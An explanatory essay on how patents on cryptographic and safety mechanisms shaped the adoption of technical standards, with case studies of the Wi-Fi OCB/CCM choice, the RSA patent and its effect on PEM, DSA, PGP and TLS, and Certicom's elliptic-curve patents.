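# Patents on security and safety mechanisms, and how they affect the adoption of standards

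## What a patent does to a technical standard

A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different makers work together, or sets a common level of quality or safety for them. A patent is a right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. When a standard requires a patented mechanism, anyone who builds to the standard may need the patent owner's permission. Some will pay for it, while others will wait or use something else. Engineers have run into this problem with encryption, password logins, email and table saws, and now in work on standards for AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf with little supervision.

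In 2001 the committee that writes IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi standard, was choosing how to encrypt wireless traffic. Its draft relied on AES, a cipher that anyone may use and that scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes. Applying such a cipher to a message of any length requires a method called a mode of operation, and the draft specified one called OCB. OCB both hides a message and reveals tampering, and it runs the cipher about once per block. OCB's inventor, the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, had a patent application pending, so the draft included the sentence "Implementors shall obtain a license for this algorithm". In comments collected in IEEE's *Motions to resolve comments on AES algorithms*, one reviewer found this inconsistent with an earlier statement that AES carried no known claims.

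Three participants, Ferguson, Housley and Whiting, objected to OCB. In *AES Mode Choices* (2001), they proposed combining two techniques more than twenty years old, one for encrypting and one for detecting tampering, and told the committee that no patents covered either. The resulting mode, CCM, became mandatory even though it runs the cipher about twice per block. In *A Critique of CCM*, Rogaway and Wagner (2003) wrote that the licence was the reason for the opposition to OCB.

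### What a patent covers and whom it binds

To obtain a patent, an inventor must describe an invention fully enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and satisfy a patent office that it is new and not obvious. Nobody else may then make, use or sell the invention commercially without the owner's consent, usually given as a licence. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the usual justification in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, which says that without protection, free riders could take an inventor's work, and inventors would invest less or keep their methods secret. Patents are national or regional, so the same mechanism may need a licence in some countries but not others.

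A patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define the invention, determine what others may not do. Under Article 69 of the European Patent Convention, reproduced in the EPO's *Effects of the European patent and the European patent application*, the claims determine the scope of protection, and the description and drawings are used to interpret them. A product literally infringes a claim only if it practises every element, as Cotropia and Lemley (2008) explain in *Copying in Patent Law*. A hypothetical claim might have three elements: splitting a message into blocks, combining each block with a mask derived from a secret key, and encrypting the result. A program that does all three infringes even if it adds another step, such as compressing the output. A program that never uses masks does not literally infringe, and deliberately omitting them to avoid the patent is called a design-around.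 A court may still decide that whatever replaced the masks is equivalent to them, so a trivial substitution is not safe.

Standards committees often have to judge patent claims before their wording is final. Many patent offices publish an application only 18 months after filing, and the claims can change before the patent is granted. In the Wi-Fi dispute, Ferguson and colleagues counted three claimants (Rogaway, Charanjit Jutla of IBM and Virgil Gligor), each convinced that a pending patent would cover OCB.

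A patent generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, provided the owner pays the renewal fees. An older American rule applies to several well-known cryptographic patents. Under USPTO's *2701 Patent Term*, a US patent whose application was filed before June 8, 1995, and which was in force on that date or granted later, lasts 20 years from filing or 17 years from grant, whichever ends later. A patent filed in January 1990 and granted in January 1994 would therefore have lasted until January 2011.

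A programmer who has never heard of a patent is as liable for infringing it as one who copied it, whereas copyright and trade-secret law penalise taking something from its owner. This difference matters a great deal to standards. Cotropia and Lemley studied how common copying is in patent cases. In a random sample of 193 US patent complaints, only 21 (10.9%) alleged it. Among 1,871 published decisions, courts found copying in 33 (1.76%). In computers and software, fewer than 3% of cases included an allegation of copying. Some copying surely goes unmentioned, because plaintiffs can win without alleging it. But evidence of copying can help a plaintiff win increased damages, so lawyers have a reason to raise it when they can.

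Since 2011 US law has offered a narrow defence to some people who were using an invention before the patent owner applied. The defendant must have begun commercial use more than a year before the application, and the defence covers only continued use at the same physical location. Lemley (2025), in *Where Are All the Prior Art Users in Patent Cases?*, found four substantive rulings on the defence in fourteen years, only one of which applied it. Vermont (2006), in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, proposed a broader defence for anyone who invents independently before receiving notice of the earlier invention, but US law contains no such rule. A standards committee can therefore design a mechanism independently and still write a specification that nobody can follow without infringing someone else's patent.

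### Essential patents and the terms on offer

A patent is standard-essential when nobody can follow the standard without infringing it. Many patents related to a standard are not essential. For example, a patent on a faster circuit for AES affects only the makers who want that circuit. JD Supra's *Disclosures of Essential Patents to SDOs* quotes the definition used by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, which requires that compliance without infringement be impossible "on technical (but not commercial) grounds". If a second method also complies but costs ten times as much, the patent on the cheaper method is not essential under this definition, although every manufacturer will want a licence to it. Pending applications also fall outside the definition, since as a rule nobody can infringe an application. ETSI says its policy addresses the risk that firms could waste their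 investment in a standard if an essential patent turned out to be unavailable.

How much an essential patent burdens implementers depends on what its owner will offer. The burden is lightest when nobody needs a licence, because the owner has let the patent lapse or has made a patent pledge, a public promise not to assert it. A royalty-free licence costs nothing but may come with conditions, such as a promise not to sue the owner in return. A FRAND licence (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, often called RAND in the United States) may include a fee, and parties have long litigated what counts as reasonable. Ferguson and colleagues warned the Wi-Fi committee that such words are subjective, "especially after standard is done". Some owners negotiate only case by case, so implementers cannot budget in advance, and some refuse to license at all.

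The common patent policy of ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC narrows a patent holder's options to three: license the patent free of charge, license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or refuse. If the holder refuses, the standard must not contain anything that depends on the patent. The parties negotiate licences outside the standards bodies.

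A patent owner can set different terms for different users and uses. In an open letter to firms interested in Wi-Fi, Rogaway (2002) offered a one-time licence for Wi-Fi products at $100,000 and a broader one at $200,000. Non-commercial use was free, and developers of freeware could ask for a royalty-free licence. Makers of software toolkits had to negotiate individually, which mattered because most programmers take their encryption from a toolkit instead of writing it. Brim (2004), in *Guidelines for Working Groups on Intellectual Property Issues*, describes a company that would license its patent for its own router protocol but not for a similar one being developed at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the Internet's protocols. The IETF expects participants to disclose patents they know of, but it does not set licence terms.

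### Five effects on uptake

A mechanism is encumbered if people need a patent licence to use it, or reasonably fear that they do. Encumbered mechanisms can still spread. Brim wrote that by 2004 most of the useful technologies brought to the IETF came with a claim to patent rights, and that the claim mattered little compared with the engineering if the licence terms were good enough. When encumbrance does affect adoption, it does so in one or more of five ways.

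The simplest effect of a patent on a standard is delay, as implementers wait for the patent to expire. Committees take expiry dates into account. In the 1990s, an IETF group working on encrypted email required public-key cryptography partly because the patents on it had only a few years left, even though the patent holder had a record of enforcing its rights. Patents can also delay the committee's own work. The IETF's earlier rules held a standard at its first stage until every patent claimant had given specific assurances about licensing. When a claimant balked during work on encryption for point-to-point links, the standard needed a special exception to advance, and Brim thought it might otherwise have stayed blocked permanently.

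Wi-Fi switched mechanisms instead. Switching takes design time, but it can give the public a new, free tool such as CCM, which its designers later offered to the IETF and to NIST, the US standards agency.

Avoiding a patented mechanism can harm a standard if the replacement is worse. Brim warned that passing over patented technology "may produce a weaker Internet", since some fields have no unpatented alternative. A worse mechanism may still resist attack. Rogaway and Wagner faulted CCM largely for inefficiency and complexity. For example, it cannot start encrypting until the length of the message is known. They suspected that engineers had accepted CCM in large part because it had attracted little criticism and no competing proposal.

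A committee can also keep a patent-encumbered mechanism in the standard but make it optional. Every product that claims to follow the standard must implement the mandatory features, while manufacturers add optional ones only if they see a reason to. This seems to have happened to OCB. Rogaway's page *OCB: Links* points to a Wi-Fi security specification that still included OCB, under the name WRAP, but CCM had replaced it as the mandatory mode.

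Finally, people may avoid a mechanism because they cannot find out whether patents cover it or what a licence would require. An IETF group on storage networks had already decided to require a password protocol called SRP when it learned of two more possible patent claims. One of the possible claimants did not want to spend the time to determine whether it had a claim. The group struggled to get concrete licensing terms in either case, heard discouraging rumours, and dropped SRP. Such doubt can outlast the patent. Rogaway eventually let his OCB patents lapse by no longer paying the fees. Yet after Callas (2021) recommended OCB as free of patent problems in a February 2021 message, *AES GCM insecure vs OCB1/OCB3 ??*, another engineer replied that as far as he could see it was still not allowed for IPsec, a protocol that encrypts network traffic, and asked for a public statement.

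### Why security and safety mechanisms are a special case

Buyers pay for ordinary features they want, such as a sharper screen, so a manufacturer who leaves one out to save on licences loses sales. That pressure is weaker for security, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Someone who secures a home router, for example, also protects the strangers whom a hijacked router would have attacked. Buyers also find it hard to judge how secure a product is. Lemley's *Antitrust, Intellectual Property and Standard Setting Organizations* gives this difficulty as a reason for having safety standards, since without them people may buy dangerous products because they cost less. A manufacturer who expects almost no extra revenue from a protective mechanism has little financial reason to pay even a modest licence fee or consult a patent lawyer.

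Many security mechanisms, such as link encryption, also work only if the devices at both ends of a connection support the same method. If a share *p* of devices supports a mechanism and devices connect at random, the share of protected connections is *p*². When half of all devices support it, a quarter of connections are protected. If every device supported it and a patent then led manufacturers to drop it from a tenth of them, the share of protected connections would fall from 100% to 81%.

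Real connections are not random, and a large company can sometimes equip both ends. Still, the squaring helps explain why engineers argue so hard over which mechanism is mandatory. The squaring does not apply to safety devices that work on their own, such as a table saw brake, which protects the saw's user regardless of which saws other people own.

### The problem of proof

It is much harder to show that a patent held a mechanism back than to describe how it might have, because slow uptake usually has several causes. Ferguson and colleagues listed patents first among the eight points on which they compared the two designs, but they also had technical objections to OCB. It needs circuits for decryption as well as encryption, and a chip that only encrypts takes up roughly half to two-thirds of the area of one that does both. OCB could protect less of the information outside the message itself.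 It was also new, and "in crypto, new is dangerous". They granted that OCB was twice as fast in software. Rogaway (2001), in *AES modes*, replied that much of the critique was valid. Without the patents, the Wi-Fi committee might have kept OCB for its speed or still dropped it for the sake of smaller chips.

Slides, minutes and mailing-list posts by the people who made a decision are better evidence than later recollections, especially if they mention the patent before anyone knew the outcome. The writers' interests still matter. Ferguson and colleagues were promoting their own design, and Rogaway had reason to prefer the view that OCB lost because of its licensing, not its merits.

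When a standard replaces a patented mechanism with one that is worse in ways engineers normally care about, the substitution is evidence that the patent influenced the choice. CCM does twice the work of the mechanism it replaced, which suggests that patents caused the change, but its smaller circuits are a possible technical reason for it. Comparing countries can also help because patents apply only where they are granted, though this is less useful for products that ship worldwide in a single version.

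The closest thing to an experiment on how a patent affects adoption is what happens after it ends, because the mechanism stays the same while the legal risk disappears on a known date. A sharp rise in adoption soon afterwards is good evidence that the patent had been holding it back. The absence of a rise is much weaker evidence that the patent had no effect, because a substitute may already be in wide use. For example, manufacturers had been shipping Wi-Fi equipment with CCM, a substitute for OCB, for well over a decade when Salz relayed the news that the OCB patents had been abandoned to an IETF-hosted cryptography list in 2021 (*OCB patents are abandoned; freely usable*).

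## RSA: a patent on the main public-key method, 1983–2000

The US patent on RSA ended in September 2000, after 17 years in which some standards committees required the method and others worked around it. RSA is a form of public-key cryptography. In older encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key, and somebody has to deliver it safely before they can communicate. With a public-key method, each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key can decrypt it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

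Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. Their method, Diffie–Hellman, lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line, but it does not encrypt messages. In *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described RSA, which could both encrypt and sign messages.

### The method and the claims

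RSA works with remainders. For example, multiplying the prime numbers 5 and 11 gives 55. Subtracting one from each prime gives 4 and 10, whose least common multiple is 20. RSA then uses two exponents whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, such as 3 and 7. The public key is 3 together with 55, and the private key is 7.

To send the number 8, the sender cubes it to get 512 and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 17. The recipient raises 17 to the seventh power and divides by 55, which leaves 8. To sign the number 8, the owner of the private key raises it to the seventh power and divides by 55, which leaves 2. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 2, which gives 8. An eavesdropper who factored 55 into 5 and 11 could work out the private key. Real keys therefore use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to factor their product.

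MIT's patent, *Cryptographic communications system and method* (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1983), claimed these steps as parts of a communications system. Its first claim covers a system with a channel, an encoder that performs the first calculation, and a decoder that reverses it. Another claim covers signing at one terminal and checking at another. Further claims cover circuits that compute the powers by repeated squaring and multiplication, a standard shortcut for large exponents.

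The first claim also requires that the public exponent share no factor with the least common multiple (20 in the example). Michael Rabin's similar system, from 1979, squares the message, so its exponent is 2. Subtracting one from any large prime gives an even number, so the multiple is always even and shares the factor 2 with the exponent. On a literal reading, Rabin's system therefore falls outside the claim, although a court might have found it equivalent. Bernstein, a cryptographer who campaigns against patents of this kind, writes in *US patent 4405829, Rivest Shamir Adleman, RSA cryptosystem* that legal threats nonetheless shut down a free implementation of Rabin's system in the early 1990s.

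### Why RSA was free outside the United States

The inventors let Martin Gardner describe RSA in *Scientific American* in August 1977, and MIT applied for a patent on December 14. American law let inventors file up to a year after disclosing an invention, but most other countries had no such grace period, so MIT could not obtain patents there. The US patent was granted on September 20, 1983, and ran for 17 years, until September 20, 2000.

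Stanford University owned the Diffie–Hellman patent, *Cryptographic apparatus and method* (Hellman, Diffie and Merkle, 1980), which was filed in September 1977. It expired in September 1997, 20 years after filing, the later of the two possible dates. Its validity was doubtful because Diffie and Hellman had presented their ideas at a conference in June 1976, more than a year before the application. O'Reilly's *U.S. Patent 4,200,770 [Hellman et al., 1977]* leaves to the courts the question of whether such a talk counted as disclosure.

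RSA's own patent applied only in the United States, but other public-key patents existed abroad. Stanford held another US patent, on work by Hellman and Ralph Merkle, who are also named as inventors on a Canadian public-key patent. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in *Evolution of the Digital Signature Standard* (1994), an appendix to a report for the US Congress, that Stanford considered this US patent to cover any public-key system, including RSA, and that variations of it existed in 11 other countries. Designers of Internet standards nevertheless assumed that people outside the United States could use RSA without a licence.

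### Public Key Partners

The three inventors formed a company, RSA Data Security, in 1982 and obtained an exclusive licence from MIT. Stanford's patents remained separate until 1990, when both universities gave sublicensing rights to a new partnership, Public Key Partners (PKP), to which RSA Data Security belonged. In *Public Key Standards and Licenses*, Fougner (1991), PKP's director of licensing, listed the four patents in the pool and asserted that they covered "all known methods of practicing the art of Public Key". Fougner promised licences for RSA signatures on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

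The pool spared manufacturers from negotiating with two universities, but an engineer who wanted to avoid RSA's terms by using Diffie–Hellman had to go to the same licensor. Schneier (1996) reported in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that PKP said it had never refused anyone a licence, but at least two companies said it had refused them. He added that every legal challenge to the patents had been settled before judgment, so companies had to decide whether to pay without a ruling on how far the patents reached.

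### Privacy-Enhanced Mail

Privacy-Enhanced Mail (PEM) was an early Internet standard for encrypted and signed email. *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail* (Kent and Linn, 1989) specified RSA because it could do everything the system needed, had stood up to years of scrutiny and ran fairly efficiently. Each user would need a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person. RSA Data Security would sign certificates for $25 every two years. The fee included a licence to use RSA only for protecting email, and the licence did not cover selling software.

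The patent also shaped the design of the system. Kent and Linn proposed that RSA Data Security hold the signing keys of most participating organisations and sign certificates on their behalf, so that all the signing keys would be protected to the same high standard and the company would be paid for each certificate. An organisation that wanted to sign its own certificates would have needed strict accounting and an elaborate legal agreement with the company. Foreign users and the US government, which had a free licence because it had funded the research, could set up their own arrangements.

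By 1993 PEM had become a proposed IETF standard. *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail* (Balenson, 1993) required all PEM software that used public keys to support RSA, the only public-key method the standard defined. Software could use shared secret keys instead. The prospect of the patents expiring had reassured the group, although the RSA patent still had more than seven years to run. Brim gives a weightier reason for accepting the patents: no unpatented technology was nearly as good, and a substitute would have damaged the standard more than the patents did, even though the patent holder preferred selling software to selling licences.

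PEM failed to catch on. Entrust, a vendor of certificate software, blames the decision to make one company the global certifier and fix its price. That criticism fits the 1989 plan better than the 1993 revision, which moved the top of the hierarchy to a body under the Internet Society. Royalties were only part of the burden on users. Under the 1989 plan, anyone whose employer had no official to vouch for its staff had to fill in a paper form, have a notary endorse it, and send it with a cheque or money order. Few people would have done this for email even if the certificate had been free.

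### The government's signature standard

NIST began choosing a public-key standard for the federal government in 1982. RSA Data Security was willing to negotiate, but NIST abandoned the project at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. When the two agencies resumed discussions in 1989, the NIST members of their joint group preferred RSA because it could both sign and encrypt, but the NSA preferred its own method, which could only sign. In August 1991 NIST proposed the NSA's method, the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA).

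NIST said it passed over RSA partly because it wanted a royalty-free standard. The Office of Technology Assessment's history confirms that patents had always been a concern, but it also gives reasons to doubt that they decided the matter. The NSA had stopped the 1982 project even though a licence was on offer, and it had an obvious interest in a standard that did not spread encryption. A NIST official insisted that NIST had made the final choice itself. Major computer companies objected to the proposal because they had already built RSA into their products and did not want to support a second method. The proposal drew 90 negative comments and 13 endorsements.

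Claus Schnorr, a German mathematician, claimed that DSA infringed a US patent he had obtained in 1991 on a related signature method. The US government had rights in the MIT and Stanford inventions because it had funded them, but it had none in Schnorr's. PKP acquired the sublicensing rights to Schnorr's patent too, so the company licensing RSA now also controlled the most serious patent claim against DSA, the supposedly free alternative. Under the law at the time, Schnorr's patent would last until 2008, long after most of PKP's other patents had expired.

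In June 1993 NIST proposed to settle with PKP by giving it an exclusive licence to the government's DSA patent. Walker (1993), in *DSS Patent Settlement*, circulated the official notice on a mailing list. Under the proposal, private individuals, non-commercial users and governments would pay nothing. Commercial sellers would pay up to 5% of the price of software or 2.5% of the price of hardware, falling to 1% on any part of the price above $1,000. The royalty on a $5,000 encryption device would be at most $65, subject to minimum fees. After three years, commercial certifiers would also owe $1 per certificate for each year it was valid. Walker complained that NIST had held a public forum that same month without mentioning the plan.

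Most of the potential users who commented objected, and the Clinton administration concluded that only a royalty-free method would spread widely. NIST approved DSA in May 1994 without the settlement. It offered its own patent free worldwide and said that the government knew of no other patent that DSA would infringe (NIST, 1993). The IETF lists this statement under July 1993, but it was evidently written later, since it refers to the finished standard. When the Office of Technology Assessment finished its report, PKP had not decided whether to sue. The standard had taken 33 months from proposal to approval, and the office attributed the most recent delay to the licensing dispute and the government's wish to avoid royalties.

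### Four protocols of the late 1990s

The Diffie–Hellman patent expired in September 1997, and the government was offering DSA free, so standards committees could now use the two together in place of RSA. PEM's designers had lacked this option. Four Internet protocols from these years made the combination mandatory: TLS, which secures web connections; S/MIME and OpenPGP, which secure email; and SSH, which secures remote logins. OpenPGP used Elgamal, an encryption method derived from Diffie–Hellman.

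| Protocol | Mandatory public-key methods | Status of RSA | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPGP (1998) | Elgamal, DSA | Recommended | None in the 2007 revision |
| TLS 1.0 (1999) | Diffie–Hellman, DSA | Optional | RSA mandatory in TLS 1.1 (2006) |
| S/MIME version 3 (1999) | Diffie–Hellman, DSA | Recommended | RSA encryption mandatory in version 3.1 (2004) |
| SSH (drafted from 1997, published 2006) | Diffie–Hellman, DSA | Recommended | Newer methods added later |

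The TLS 1.0 specification included a notice that RSA Data Security held exclusive sublicensing rights to the RSA patent. Brim records that the SSH group's patent issue was resolved outside the IETF. S/MIME shows the patent's effect most clearly. Version 2, which software companies had designed outside the IETF, required RSA. The IETF's version 3 replaced RSA as the mandatory method a year before the patent expired, and version 3.1 restored it in 2004, four years after the patent expired. RSA itself had not changed in the meantime. Popularity cannot explain why the IETF dropped RSA, though it may partly explain the return, since most software used RSA by 2004.

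The choice of mandatory method had less effect on the web. Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers had RSA licences, according to Pinsent Masons' *encryption patent is released two weeks early*. Web sites used RSA almost universally, whatever TLS required. A free method was available, but sites had little reason to adopt it when their visitors' browsers already included RSA.

### PGP and RSAREF

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email that used RSA without a licence, in 1991. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, wrote to organisations that distributed PGP and demanded that they stop. Bernstein quotes Simson Garfinkel's book on PGP, which reports that CompuServe and America Online removed the program from their systems and that Bidzos also pursued universities. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reportedly removed its copy.

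RSA Data Security gave free software a legal way to use RSA by publishing RSAREF, a library of RSA code that American programmers could use without charge in non-commercial programs. In 1994 MIT began distributing a version of PGP built on RSAREF, which resolved the patent problem for private users in the United States. Businesses had to buy a separately licensed edition. Programmers abroad did not need RSAREF, and US export rules restricted sending it to them, so they maintained an international version of PGP with different code for the arithmetic.

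Maintaining two versions took extra work, and it could make the American one less safe. In December 1999 researchers disclosed a flaw in RSAREF that could let an attacker take over some SSH servers. Many Americans were using the library only because of the patent, while administrators elsewhere could build SSH without it.

### September 2000

RSA Security (2000), as the company was by then called, gave up its rights on September 6, two weeks before the patent was due to expire. Leyden (2000) reported in *RSA releases encryption code* that competitors dismissed the release as an empty gesture. Möller (2000), a developer of the free encryption library OpenSSL, cited the announcement in the project's change log the day it was made. On a cryptography mailing list, Stewart (2000) asked when someone would write a public-domain replacement for RSAREF. The moderator replied that Europeans already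 had, and that Americans could now use it legally.

Prices also fell. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish company, had charged $10,000 to $20,000 for a toolkit for adding encryption to programs. RSA Security's licensing terms had kept Baltimore from selling it in the United States. According to IT World Canada's *RSA encryption patent released*, Baltimore said it would now give away a limited version. Analysts expected smaller firms that could not afford the fees to benefit most.

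The deployment figures published at the time cover the period before the patent expired. RSA Security reported having more than 800 companies as customers and more than half a billion copies of applications containing its software. According to Pinsent Masons, around 90% of products sold with encryption used RSA's technology. No comparable count from a year or two later shows whether growth sped up. The networking engineer Christian Huitema recalled that RSA became easier to deploy after the patent expired (Huitema (2014), in *To what is Anderson referring here?*), but this is one person's recollection 14 years later.

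### Did the patent hold encryption back?

In 2000 Zimmermann told a reporter that public-key patents had done more than the NSA to suppress the technology. RSA Security's spokesman, Steve Casey, replied that RSA could hardly have become the de facto standard if its licensing terms had been so onerous. Both were interested parties, and RSA's dominance is weak evidence for Casey's claim, because a method can account for 90% of encryption products even if its patent keeps the total number of products small.

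The stronger part of the company's case is how it used the revenue. It wrote and maintained the BSAFE toolkit, persuaded large software companies to build encryption into mass-market products, and published specifications for using RSA that became the basis of many later standards. Diffie, whose own invention had been in the PKP pool, said that the company had given "pretty good value for the money", and thought the technology was better off with someone selling it than if it had merely been available. The case for rewarding the invention itself is weaker, because the inventors had made RSA public before MIT applied for the patent, and Rabin wrote that he had found a similar system independently.

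Export controls are the main rival explanation for slow uptake. US companies could not get permission to export products with RSA keys longer than 512 bits, and researchers had broken a key of that length by 1999. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) describes a conflict between intelligence gathering and the needs of businesses and manufacturers. Tech Monitor reported that the council's wider study found the controls were damaging the American industry.

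The effects of the patent and of US export controls can be partly separated by looking at where each applied. The patent applied inside the United States, where export rules did not limit what companies could sell. Abroad, RSA needed no licence, but American products contained weak keys. The patent therefore cannot explain the weak encryption in exported browsers, and export controls cannot explain why Baltimore stayed out of the US toolkit market or why America Online removed PGP. PGP's American developers faced both obstacles, and federal prosecutors spent three years investigating Zimmermann over its spread abroad. The end of the patent does not help separate the two effects, because the government relaxed the export rules in the same year.

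Slow computers played some part. PEM's specification encouraged users to choose 3 as their public exponent, which makes checking a certificate much faster than 65,537, the other value it allowed. But speed does not explain why committees preferred DSA, which critics had called too slow for commercial use.

Demand probably affected adoption more than the patent did. Online shops needed encryption to take card payments, and they got it in the 1990s while the patent was in force, because browser makers paid for licences and their users paid nothing extra. Few people sought out encryption for their email, and encrypted email between individuals remained rare long after 2000, even though anyone could by then write a free program for it and publish it almost anywhere.

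## Elliptic-curve cryptography and the Certicom patents

Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed elliptic-curve cryptography, a form of public-key cryptography, in 1985. Nobody had patented it as a whole, and it was available while companies were paying for RSA. It could match RSA's protection with much shorter keys, yet programmers were slow to adopt it. One reason was that Certicom, a Canadian company, held patents on many techniques for using elliptic curves, and outsiders could not easily tell what those patents covered.

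### Shorter keys

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of points (*x*, *y*) for which both sides of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 leave the same remainder when divided by a chosen prime number. If the prime is 17, the point (5, 1) is on the curve because both sides leave a remainder of 1. A fixed rule "adds" two points to produce a third. Adding (5, 1) to itself gives (6, 3), and adding (5, 1) again gives (10, 6).

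Two people can use this to agree on a secret. Alice picks the private number 2 and publishes twice the starting point, (6, 3). Bob picks 3 and publishes three times the starting point, (10, 6). Alice doubles Bob's point, Bob triples Alice's, and both reach (16, 13), which is six times the starting point. An eavesdropper would have to work out one of the private numbers from the published points, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer when the prime is large. This is the elliptic-curve version of Diffie–Hellman, called ECDH. ECDSA is the corresponding version of DSA, the government's signature method.

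On a curve with *n* points, the best known general attacks take about √*n* steps, as McGrew, Igoe and Salter explain in *Fundamental Elliptic Curve Cryptography Algorithms* (2011). A 256-bit curve therefore costs an attacker about 2¹²⁸ steps, or 128 bits of security. Faster methods exist for factoring, so RSA needs longer keys to give the same protection. NIST's guidance treats these sizes as comparable:

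| Security (bits) | Elliptic-curve key (bits) | RSA key (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 112 | 224 | 2,048 |
| 128 | 256 | 3,072 |
| 192 | 384 | 7,680 |
| 256 | 512 | 15,360 |

Certicom's *FAQ About the NSA Deal* cites the last row and describes RSA keys as growing exponentially. That overstates the growth, because going from 128 to 256 bits of security doubles the length of the curve key and multiplies that of the RSA key by five. Shorter keys were still a large advantage for phones and smart cards, but they mattered less to a web server in 2000, when 1,024-bit RSA keys were normal.

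### The free method and the patented techniques

Koblitz and Miller published the basic method without patenting it, so nobody else could validly patent it later. Stanford's older Diffie–Hellman patent may also have covered key agreement on curves, which is Bernstein's view in *Patents*, but it expired in 1997. After that, the patents in force covered particular techniques rather than the basic method.

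In a letter to SECG, an industry group that wrote elliptic-curve standards, Certicom (2005) listed 16 granted patents that an implementer might need to license. Six concerned MQV, a protocol that lets two parties agree on a key and confirm who holds it in the same step. Two concerned point compression, which roughly halves the data needed to send a curve point. Others concerned the ECDSA signature scheme, compact certificates, key generation and a defence against attackers who force a shared key into a few guessable values. Certicom also described ten classes of pending applications, in terms as broad as "Methods to improve the performance of elliptic-curve arithmetic", and warned that the list might be incomplete.

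An engineer could read this letter and not know whether a given program infringed. RSA's patent had covered the method itself, so anyone using RSA in the United States knew they needed a licence. With elliptic curves, infringement depended on how the programmer had written the arithmetic, which checks the program made and how it sent points on the curve.

Other companies' patents added to the doubt. Richard Crandall had patented elliptic-curve cryptography with primes that make division easy, and Apple reportedly came to own the patents. Bernstein thought they arguably covered the US government's standard curves, but that earlier publication made them invalid. His *US patent 5159632, Crandall, elliptic-curve cryptography* reports that Koblitz found an article by Bender and Castagnoli that the publisher dated to June 1990, 15 months before Crandall applied. Bernstein knew of no attempt to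 enforce the patent.

Schnorr's signature patent also affected elliptic-curve cryptography, although his scheme did not originally use curves. The list *patents in crypto*, by mimoo, describes DSA and ECDSA as NIST's way of avoiding the patent. Schnorr-style elliptic-curve signatures spread only after the patent expired in 2008. The best known, Ed25519, appeared in 2011.

### Point compression and the case against the patent

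A sender can omit the second coordinate of the point (6, 3) from the example. Putting 6 into the curve's equation gives 230, which has a remainder of 9 when divided by 17. The second coordinate must be 3 or 14, the only two values whose squares have the same remainder. One is odd and the other even, so the first coordinate plus a single bit identifies the point. On a 256-bit curve, this shortens a point from 64 bytes to 33.

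Key agreement does not need the extra bit. If Bob triples (6, 14) instead of (6, 3), the result is (16, 4) instead of (16, 13). The first coordinate is 16 either way, so Alice and Bob can use 16 as their secret and ignore the second coordinate.

Certicom owned US patent 6,141,420, which Vanstone, Ronald Mullin and Gordon Agnew obtained in October 2000. Its claim 29 has three parts: one party sends a coordinate of a point, the other party has the parameters of the curve, and that party computes the missing coordinate from them. Further claims add "identifying information" such as the single bit.

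To defeat a patent claim with an earlier publication, a challenger must first establish which publications are early enough. In *ECC patents?*, the OpenSSL developer Moeller (2005) worked out the cutoff from the application's dates. It was filed in January 1997 but traced back to an application from July 1994. Because US law allows a one-year grace period, anything published before July 1993 would count against the patent even if the inventors could rely on the 1994 date.

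In the original paper, from a 1985 conference, Miller remarked that key exchange requires sending only the *x*-coordinate. Bernstein, in *Irrelevant patents on elliptic-curve cryptography*, used this to defend Curve25519, a key-agreement method Bernstein had published in 2005. Curve25519 never computes the *y*-coordinate, so on a literal reading it lacks the last part of claim 29. If a court read the claim more broadly, so that sending *x* alone infringed, the claim would also cover what Miller had published and would be invalid, so Curve25519 is safe on either reading.

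Miller's remark is less useful to a programmer who recovers the second coordinate, as signatures generally require. For that case, Moeller pointed to a paper that Harper, Menezes and Vanstone presented in May 1992, which describes sending one extra bit. The printed proceedings came out in February 1993, 17 months before the first patent application. One of the patent's inventors co-wrote this paper, the publication that most clearly anticipated the patent.

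Moeller thought this settled the matter for curves like the one in the example. He knew of no early publication for binary curves, a different family that suits hardware, and standard builds of OpenSSL left out compression for them. But the 1992 paper gives a method for binary curves as well. A specialist who had the paper missed this passage, and users lost a feature as a result.

The argument looks strong, but no court ever ruled on it. American courts presume a granted patent valid, so even a correct argument does little for a volunteer project that must pay lawyers to prove it. Ed25519 compressed its points from the start, and a Stack Exchange contributor knew of no lawsuit over it.

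Leaving out compression added a few bytes and also created a security risk. A program that accepts both coordinates must check that they form a point on the curve, because an attacker can otherwise send false points and learn the private key from the replies. Researchers carried out this attack on real TLS software in 2015. Bernstein's *The first 10 years of Curve25519* lists protection against it without a separate check among the benefits of the design. Certicom claimed patent rights in both compression and methods of checking keys, which created legal uncertainty about two ways of preventing the attack. It is not clear that either claim caused anyone to omit the check.

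### Certicom's offers to standards bodies

Certicom disclosed its patent claims to the IETF early and repeatedly. According to the IETF's *Certicom's Patent Claim pertaining to ECDSA* (1999), the company wrote in April 1999 that it had patents pending on compression, key checking and computing techniques. It offered licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms to anyone who would license relevant patents in return. Five months later, Blake-Wilson (1999) made a similar statement for Certicom about elliptic curves in IPsec. The techniques listed there "include, but are not limited to" compression, key checking and a few others, so readers could not treat the list as complete.

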